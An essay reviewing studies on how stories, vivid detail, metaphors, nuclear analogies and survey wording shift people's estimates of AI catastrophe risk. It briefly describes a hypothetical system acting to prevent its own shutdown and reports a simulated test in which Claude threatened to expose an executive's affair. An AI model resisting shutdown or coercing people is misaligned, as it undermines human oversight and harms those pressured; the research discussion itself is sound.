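Education researchers call material "seductive details" when it is interesting but irrelevant to the point of a lesson. In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a text explaining how lightning forms. Some versions also included facts about people struck by lightning. Students who read these versions remembered less of the explanation and were worse at using it to solve problems. The details did less harm at the end of the text than at the beginning, which suggests that early details led readers to expect a text about something else.

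Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope combined the results of many such experiments in *Keep It Coherent* (2020). On average, seductive details reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation. This reduction is smaller than the average benefit Mar and colleagues found for stories, but the two figures come from different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net effect of a detailed story.

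As in the experiments on vividness and persuasion, the effect of a detail depends on whether it helps to explain the point. Naming the four countries where the Tamarisk model rents servers, for example, would not help readers.

### Concrete or abstract first

Even relevant concrete details can make an idea harder to apply elsewhere. In *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math* (2008), Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler taught undergraduates a kind of arithmetic that starts again after three, so that two plus two leaves one. Some learned it with arbitrary symbols and others with measuring cups, where two thirds of a cup plus two thirds fills one cup and leaves a third over. All the students then had to work out an unfamiliar game with the same rules. Those who had learned with symbols answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, while those who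 learned with cups got fewer than half right. Giving students two or three concrete examples helped little.

Critics replied that the game resembled the lesson with symbols, because its objects were also arbitrary. In *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?* (2011), Dirk De Bock and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result with the original game. When they tested students on a concrete task instead, those who had learned from a concrete example did better. In *The Disappearing "Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020), Dragan Trninić, Manu Kapur and Tanmay Sinha improved the concrete examples, and students taught with them did at least as well as those taught with symbols. These replies leave little support for a general rule against concrete examples, though the original finding does show that people can learn the details of a poorly chosen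 example and little else.

Teachers can also start with a concrete example and remove its details in stages, a method called concreteness fading. Nicole McNeil and Emily Fyfe tested it with the same kind of arithmetic in *"Concreteness Fading" Promotes Transfer of Mathematical Knowledge* (2012). Students who moved from a concrete version through an intermediate one to an abstract one applied the idea to a new task better than students who saw only the concrete or only the abstract version.

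For AI risk, the first stage could be the full Tamarisk story. The second could drop the company, the dates and the blackout, and describe a system that has a task, learns that its operators plan to stop it, and acts to prevent this. The last would be the general claim that a system pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off. Readers can then ask when the claim fails, for example if training has made the system willing to accept a shutdown. The story alone doesn't prompt readers to ask this, because its outcome is already fixed.

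The best order may depend on what readers already know. A blog post by Learning and the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, describes an experiment by Tobler and colleagues (2024) in which students who knew less benefited from a story, and students who knew more benefited from a story followed by a factual explanation. The post suggests that a familiar story structure reduces the load on beginners' working memory, and says research on how best to use stories in teaching is at an early stage.

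### Metaphors

A metaphor of a word or two can suggest a whole way of thinking about a problem. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Both versions of the report had the same crime figures, but one called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. More than 70% of people who read about a beast proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with about 55% of those who read about a virus. The people who read about a virus were more likely to suggest social reforms. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the figures, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

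Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers noticed that the experiment had no version without a metaphor, so it could not show which metaphor had changed people's views. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), they added a version without a metaphor and also asked for people's preferences before they read the report. In four experiments, they found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they saw.

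In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the public's view of the policy options had changed since the first study, and they found the effect again with updated measures. Two meta-analyses, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) and one by Stephanie Van Stee (2018), found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive on average than literal ones. Most of this research measured attitudes or preferred policies. Someone who reads a description of AI as a beast might want stricter rules without thinking a catastrophe is any more likely.

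In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the metaphors people come up with for AI on their own. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analyzed 11,790 of the answers. They found 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a friend, a library, a god and a thief. Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, on scales calculated with language models.

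People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. These findings are correlational. Thinking of AI as a thief might make someone distrust it, but an illustrator might also choose the word because they already believe AI companies have taken their work. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was.

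### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are one of the most common comparisons for AI. In 2023, many leading researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was about how much priority these risks deserve, but readers may take it to mean that the dangers work in the same way.

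Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, offer a useful test for such comparisons. A structural feature affects whether the solution to one problem will work for another, and a surface feature does not. The general's solution works for the doctor even though a tumour is not a fortress, but it would fail if the doctor had only one source of rays.

Surface features strongly affect which comparison comes to mind. Holyoak and Koh gave students a puzzle about repairing the filament of a light bulb with lasers. The solution was found by 81% of those who had studied the tumour puzzle in a psychology course several days earlier, compared with 10% of those who had not. Lasers look much more like medical rays than an army does. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, similarly report that people are mostly reminded of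 past situations by features such as similar characters and settings. Such features can also lead people to the wrong comparison. Holyoak and Koh cite an experiment in which superficial resemblances to historical events influenced how people proposed to resolve invented political crises. Phrases such as "arms race" may therefore bring nuclear weapons to mind before a reader has considered whether the dangers of AI have the same causes.

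| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI takeover | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | States fear falling behind rivals | States and companies fear falling behind rivals | Largely |
| Harm to outsiders | A war could harm countries that took no part | A takeover could harm people who had no say in building the system | Yes |
| Materials that inspectors can track | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and large data centres | Partly, because a finished model can be copied |
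| Ordinary use | The weapons have almost no civilian use | The same systems do useful work for many people | No |
| Source of the harm | People order an attack, or a weapon goes off by accident | The system acts against the people who run it | No |
| Restraint | Leaders fear retaliation | A system might not fear anything its makers could threaten | Not reliably |
| Evidence of the harm | Tests and the bombing of two cities | No takeover has happened | No |

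The first three rows support some practical suggestions. For example, governments that want to limit dangerous AI could study how rival states agreed to inspections, then ask what they would need to change for a technology that can be copied. The comparison also shows that several governments have built a technology that could destroy their own countries. A reader who assumed no government would do this should think it somewhat more likely that people would build dangerous AI.

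That still doesn't give the reader a probability of AI takeover. Even someone who knew the exact yearly chance of nuclear war couldn't convert it into one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but much of that record may depend on leaders deciding that an attack would be suicidal, so it is weak evidence about a system that acts without its makers' permission. False alarms that nearly led to nuclear war don't make a takeover likely either, since they involved different machines and decisions.

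The destructive power of nuclear weapons also doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. The comparison can help a reader picture how bad the worst outcome could be, but someone could accept that and still put the chance at 0.1% or at 50%. A person who instead compared AI with electricity or commercial aviation would start from a record of accidents that people learned to control, and might be reassured for reasons that have just as little to do with how AI systems behave.

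## Experiments that used AI risk texts

Researchers have given thousands of people headlines, articles, talks and stories about AI risk and recorded how their views changed. Some asked for a probability, and others asked how worried people were or what policies they supported.

### Estimates before and after

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

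Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. The videos contained warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, while one of the articles was a 500-word summary of the case. The speakers' fame or the different arguments could explain the gap just as well as any difference in vividness.

When the organization asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction within 100 years, more than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots. Yudkowsky had worried that *The Terminator* came to mind too easily, but few of these people thought of anything like it, or they did not consider it a real possibility. Yet when the question named AI, the average estimate was 13.5%. Support theory predicts a difference of this kind, because naming a danger brings evidence for it to mind. A few very high answers could also account for much of the average.

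*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar study of a live audience. Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

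| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers had more to learn from the event, so a larger change among them may be reasonable. But they also knew fewer objections to a persuasive speaker's arguments, so distortion would produce the same pattern. The fall among experts came from two people.

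The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and already put the risk at about 50%. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper about its effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report a higher number after the talk, although the poll was anonymous.

Neither study had a control group. To see why this matters, suppose a researcher randomly divides people into three groups and asks everyone for an estimate before and after reading. The average estimate rises by 1 point in the group that reads about gardening, by 4 points in the group that reads a plain argument about AI risk, and by 7 points in the group that reads the Tamarisk story, which contains the same argument. Of those 7 points, being asked twice accounts for 1, the argument for 3 and the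 storytelling for 3. With only the third group, the researcher would find a rise of 7 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from each.

Adding only the gardening group would control for the effect of repeating the question, but it would not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the storytelling. Most of the controlled experiments on AI risk have this limitation.

### Short arguments without a story

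The best available comparison for stories is a poll that tested abstract arguments. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked roughly 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a second estimate. The arguments described general mechanisms, such as AI systems competing with people or changes happening too fast to manage. One commenter noticed that they contained no concrete examples.

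In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average p(doom) rose by about 1.3 points. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. That round had only 40 people, but its result fits the earlier finding that people become less sure of an outcome when they also consider an alternative.

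One of the eleven arguments, a control, was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it did poorly at raising estimates of the risk. The differences in ratings were small, since all eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5, but the result is a reason not to use ratings of how compelling an argument is to measure whether it changes people's minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

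An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising estimates of AI risk. It implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so some participants may have reasonably lowered their estimates toward the experts' figure. A text meant as a warning can lower estimates if it contains a number smaller than readers' own estimates.

These studies can be compared by how strong the evidence would have to be to justify each change. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Evidence should multiply those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The last column of the table applies this rule to the average estimates.

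| What people read or saw | Average before | Average after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and videos (Existential Risk Observatory) | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| A talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| One short argument (AI Impacts) | about 24% | about 25% | 1.07 |

None of these changes is so large that it must be a distortion, because a good article could justify a change of that size in someone who had never heard the argument. The articles and videos had more effect than the short arguments, but they were also longer, came from well-known people and outlets, and reached a different group of participants, who started with lower estimates. The effect of concrete material therefore cannot be separated from the effects of these other differences. AI Impacts also described its poll as small and scrappy, and the way people entered their answers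 affected how often they changed them.

### Headlines, fear and hope

The largest experiments on AI risk texts tested for a different distortion: whether dramatic warnings about extinction make people care less about harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports these three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

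In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group, or about 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. A later experiment found a rise of 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

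For the capability question, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could believe that AI will be able to cause a catastrophe and still doubt that it will. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question combined different judgments, so they added separate ratings of how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. Their main text gives no figure for how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of existential risk. The clearest effect is therefore on a measure that is close to perceived probability but not identical to it.

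Headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Readers rated present harms as more likely by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment and by 0.07 in the third, but neither change was significant after correction. They rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower in the second experiment, but there was no such drop in the third. At least with short headlines, worry about one kind of AI harm does not seem to displace worry about another. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

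A master's student at Oxford tested whether the emotional tone of a longer text matters. Of 1,200 Americans, some read an article that described only the dangers of misuse and loss of control, some read a hopeful article that also covered promising efforts to reduce the danger, and some read a mixture. A control group read no article. Participants rated how large the risk was and how likely it was within five and ten years, and gave their opinions on policy.

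The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The measures of likelihood followed the same pattern. But participants found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

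Support for regulation rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. But tone appeared to have a large effect on how they rated the size of the risk, so either measure alone would have given a misleading picture of how much tone mattered.

The order of the three articles fits support theory, which predicts that describing ways to avoid a catastrophe lowers its perceived probability. But it does not show that fear distorted anyone's judgment. The hopeful article described safety work that the frightening one left out, which gave readers a reason to make lower estimates. The study also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have affected the result. The student advised readers to treat the findings with caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

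### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked Americans for their views before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. One group of 97 read a packet about AI's dangers that combined an overview of general arguments about catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a memorable account of a simulated test in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

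Another 718 people read fairly neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The explanations came in two versions, one that described the systems in human-like terms and one that did not. All the ratings in the table use five-point scales.

| Packet | Change in how positive AI's effect on society seems | Change in confidence in safety testing | Change in agreement that people may lose control |
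|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Chatbots, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Chatbots, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |

Hou and colleagues assessed the changes with Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For the danger packet, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's social effect had changed than if they had not. For safety testing the factor was 37, which is also strong evidence of a change. For loss of control it was 0.68, too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis.

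People who read a packet about AI catastrophe were slightly less inclined afterward to agree that humans might lose control, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterward they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least in the group that read about the dangers. The groups had started within 0.06 points of each other, and this one finished 0.19 to 0.63 points above the others.

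The comparison between groups therefore suggests that the packet did make loss of control seem more plausible, and that the harder questions hid the effect. People who read about chatbots also agreed more than those who read about recommendation systems, possibly because one of their articles was about how nobody fully understands chatbots, which was similar to one of the later statements.

None of these questions measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Someone who agrees that people may be unable to turn off an advanced system could put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 60%. The danger packet differed from the others in its arguments, sources and stories, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed people's views.

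### Different wording, same content

The other part of the experiment by Hou and colleagues avoids that problem by using the same articles and changing only how human the systems sounded. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models think and make decisions, while the other version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. If people read human-like descriptions as evidence that a system has intentions of its own, the human-like version should make loss of control seem more plausible.

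The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. This is a weak test of storytelling, since neither version of the neutral article had characters or a plot. But the result counts against the idea that a few vivid verbs are enough to change people's view of AI risk. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over months could still have an effect that would not show up in one session.

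They also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. They report strong evidence that the danger packet led readers to use more human-like language in their descriptions, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.7, below their own threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that comes closer to testing vividness. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot, biased facial recognition or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers measured concern about AI risks before and after reading, but did not ask for a probability.

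All the stories increased concern, but the versions with an individual victim increased it very slightly more. People who read the statistical version ended up 0.06 points lower on the concern scale than those who read about an individual (total effect b = −.06, p = .016).

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that goes through some intermediate step and a part that does not. Participants had rated how vivid the stories were, and differences in these ratings accounted for −.04 of the −.06 effect. The remaining −.02 was not significantly different from zero, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the effect. The data are less decisive, because with a standard error of .03, the remaining part could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.08 to +.04, which includes the whole original effect. The researchers also randomly assigned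 the stories but not how vivid people found them, so someone alarmed by a story for other reasons might have called it vivid because of the alarm.

The post also describes the individual stories as more vivid in the text but less vivid in a figure caption. The caption is probably a mistake. If it were right, the negative effect through vividness would mean that people became more concerned when a story was less vivid, the opposite of the post's conclusion. The raw ratings would settle the question, and the post's author wrote in a comment reply that all the data and code are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository.

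Ward's experiment drew on the identifiable victim effect, in which people help one identified person more readily than anonymous victims. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that identifying a victim increased people's distress and willingness to contribute mainly when there was only one victim. Other psychologists repeated their experiment with about 2,000 Americans and found that people contributed no more to an identified victim than to an unidentified one. A repeat of another well-known charity experiment, with about 1,000 people, also found no effect. These failed replications do not refute Ward's AI result, because they measured donations and Ward measured concern, but they make it riskier to rely on a very small effect from one experiment.

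Even when people do more to help an identified victim, vividness may not be the cause. An earlier test of four explanations found most support for a different one, that helping an identified victim often means saving everyone in the group at risk. If that is right, naming a victim should make little difference in an extinction scenario, which already threatens everyone in the group.

The most compelling story in Ward's experiment followed a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story about a hypothetical future event; the others came from news reports. An invented danger can therefore hold people's attention as well as a real one, at least when it is a chemical attack that readers can easily picture. The result is little evidence about stories of an AI takeover, which would be harder to picture and would have no obvious single victim.

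The post recommends replacing some of the odder examples in AI safety with ones that are easier to imagine. For instance, it would replace the question of what could go wrong if an AI had to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells, with a description of AI systems earning money and renting computers until there are billions of them. A commenter objected that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to raise concern, and the author accepted this. The commenter also thought that greater concern was a poor goal unless people understood something true. The experiment did not measure understanding, so it cannot show whether the more worrying stories were also more informative.

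### Which messages people prefer

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

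Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail to engage people because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. The test didn't compare these explanations or measure perceived probability. Someone can think extinction is 20% likely and still find a message about their children's safety more compelling. The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still move people a little. The music argument in the AI Impacts poll is another reason not to read such ratings as estimates of risk.

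Vivid messages did not always do better than others. One message about mental health, a short story in which an AI had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than how a message was written, and that a concrete danger in people's own lives worked better than an emotional story that seemed remote.

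They also recommend using the availability heuristic on purpose. They write that after news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot, people may think such deaths are more common than they are. They suggest using vivid stories of present harm to draw attention to AI policy, regardless of how common the harm is. Such a campaign could succeed in drawing attention while making people's estimates less accurate. If it worked, it would also show that distortion can raise the perceived risk of ordinary harms without changing the perceived risk of extinction.

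*Effective AI Outreach*, a smaller pilot study with 100 participants, reports that short explanations increased concern about AI and support for regulation. Like the message test, it measured attitudes and may help someone plan a campaign, but it does not show whether people came to think a catastrophe was more likely.

### The missing experiment

No experiment found so far varies only the detail of an AI scenario and asks for the probability of catastrophe. In the closest study, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot and studied which failures people knew about and how likely they thought those failures were. In one scenario, the chatbot recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhoea. They found that people were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such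 as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how companies collect data and build the systems. They aimed to measure awareness of everyday failures, so they did not compare a detailed account of a catastrophe with a bare one.

In a better test, researchers would ask everyone for the same probability, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, by any route. They would then randomly assign each person to read one of five texts of similar length.

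| Text | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| An article about something else | The effect of answering the question twice |
| The argument in general terms | The effect of the argument, compared with the unrelated article |
| The steps of the Tamarisk story, without names, dates or scenes | The effect of a sequence of events, compared with the general argument |
| The full Tamarisk story | The effect of vivid detail, compared with the bare steps |
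| An equally vivid story in which the engineers keep control | Whether a reassuring story lowers estimates as much as a frightening one raises them |

The argument and the stories would need to contain the same relevant information. The researchers could list every claim that bears on the risk and ask people on different sides of the debate to check that each text includes it. The full story would then add only details like the name of the company, the month of the blackout and what the engineers said to each other.

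Even then, a story might raise estimates because it helps people understand the argument. A sixth group could read the general argument and answer questions about it until they understood it. If their estimates rose as much as those of the full story's readers, better understanding could plausibly explain the story's effect. If the story still produced higher estimates, distortion would be more likely.

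One story would not be enough, because Tamarisk might be unusually convincing or silly. The researchers would need perhaps ten scenarios with different causes and endings, each written in every form. Some should include a step that seems out of character for a company or government, because the experiments on added detail suggest that such a step can lower an estimate.

After reading, people should estimate the overall chance of catastrophe before the chance of the particular story, because asking about the story first might make them use that number as a starting point for the overall estimate. Comparing the two answers would reveal any conjunction fallacies.

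Many people repeat their first answer, as 61% did at the Harvard event and 65% in the main AI Impacts round. They may not have changed their minds, or may have wanted to seem consistent. The researchers could skip the first question for half the participants and compare only the groups' answers after reading. They should also ask everyone again a week later, because stories about products kept more of their influence after a day than statistics did. Separate questions about worry and understanding would show whether a story had changed those without changing the estimate.

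Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 880 people in each group, or 4,400 for the five texts. With groups of 97, the size of the one that read the danger packet, they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, and could easily miss an effect as large as the average change in the AI Impacts poll.

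The experiment would still not show whose estimate was closest to the truth. The researchers could partly make up for this by writing similar texts about smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as whether an AI company withdraws a model after a security failure, and then checking whether people who read a detailed scenario forecast those events more or less accurately than people who read a plain argument. The results might not carry over to extinction, but they would show whether vivid detail tends to help or harm forecasts about AI.

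## Surveys and forecasts: how wording changes the number

The closest thing to a conjunction test on AI risk is a survey AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each researcher answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about catastrophe.

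One version of the question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." The second event is narrower, because AI could also cause extinction while doing exactly what people told it to, for example if a government used it to design a weapon. Under the conjunction rule, the narrower event cannot be more probable. The third version repeated the first and added a limit of 100 years.

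| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022: people | 2022: mean | 2022: median | 2023: people | 2023: mean | 2023: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In both years, researchers gave the narrower event the higher estimate. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. (This calculation uses the published standard deviations and does not come from the paper.) The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but with so few people it was only about 1.8 standard errors.

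The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reports that 47% of those asked about AI advances answered at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about inability to control AI. That small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%. The means, which differ by a factor of 1.2, are a better guide to the size of the effect. Adding causes had larger effects in Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments, although those experiments used a different kind of average.

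### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

The second wording may have reminded researchers of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. Someone who reads "future AI advances" might think of chatbots and job losses, while "inability to control" refers to the mechanism behind most arguments about AI takeover. Support theory predicts that such a reminder would raise the estimate. As with the Poland forecasts, nobody answered both versions, so either group could have been wrong.

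Some researchers may also have read the second question as taking the loss of control for granted and asking only how likely catastrophe would then be. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 30% chance that this leads to catastrophe if it happens. The correct answer is 12%, but anyone who takes the loss of control for granted will answer 30%. If 18% of people did so, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole gap. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, which should have caught the worst misunderstandings but may have missed one this subtle.

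The time limit is also an added detail, but it didn't raise the estimate. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the limit, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a detail raises an estimate mainly when it helps to explain the outcome, which "within the next 100 years" does not. Researchers would also have answered this way if they reasoned correctly and expected most of the risk to fall within a century, or if they barely noticed the limit.

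Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers also thought the survey's questions and funding had biased its results toward alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to several criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started reached the end. Researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result by answering more often, but these checks cannot rule out an effect of wording.

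The figures are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so they are better evidence about the effect of wording than about what researchers currently believe. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had posted no results on its blog by May 2026.

### Listing the good outcomes too

The same researchers also divided 100% among five categories covering every possible long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the worst category a mean of 9% in 2023, compared with 16.2% on a question only about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment.

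This gap is more than twice as large as the one between the two causes, and it also seems to be in the wrong direction. The worst category should include extinction along with other disasters, and assuming that such powerful machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk. Perhaps naming the good outcomes reminded respondents of reasons for optimism, or dividing the probability among five categories left less for each. But some researchers may not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad. Many of the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

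Wording also affected when researchers expected advanced AI to arrive. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem further away, although the two sets of questions differed in other ways.

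An even simpler change in wording, with no examples added, made a large difference to forecasts. Researchers who estimated the number of years until there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task put that point 17 years away. Others estimated the probability that this would happen within certain numbers of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

### Percentages and odds

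A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods. The survey accompanied a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduces the report by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

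The institute also asked 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

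| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median after the examples, as "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first estimates were about 600,000 times higher than the second. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance corresponds to about 270. A government weighing the cost of safety rules could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

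Karger discussed the result with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He suggested that people who want to name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, he recalled Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction before putting the chance at about 15%.

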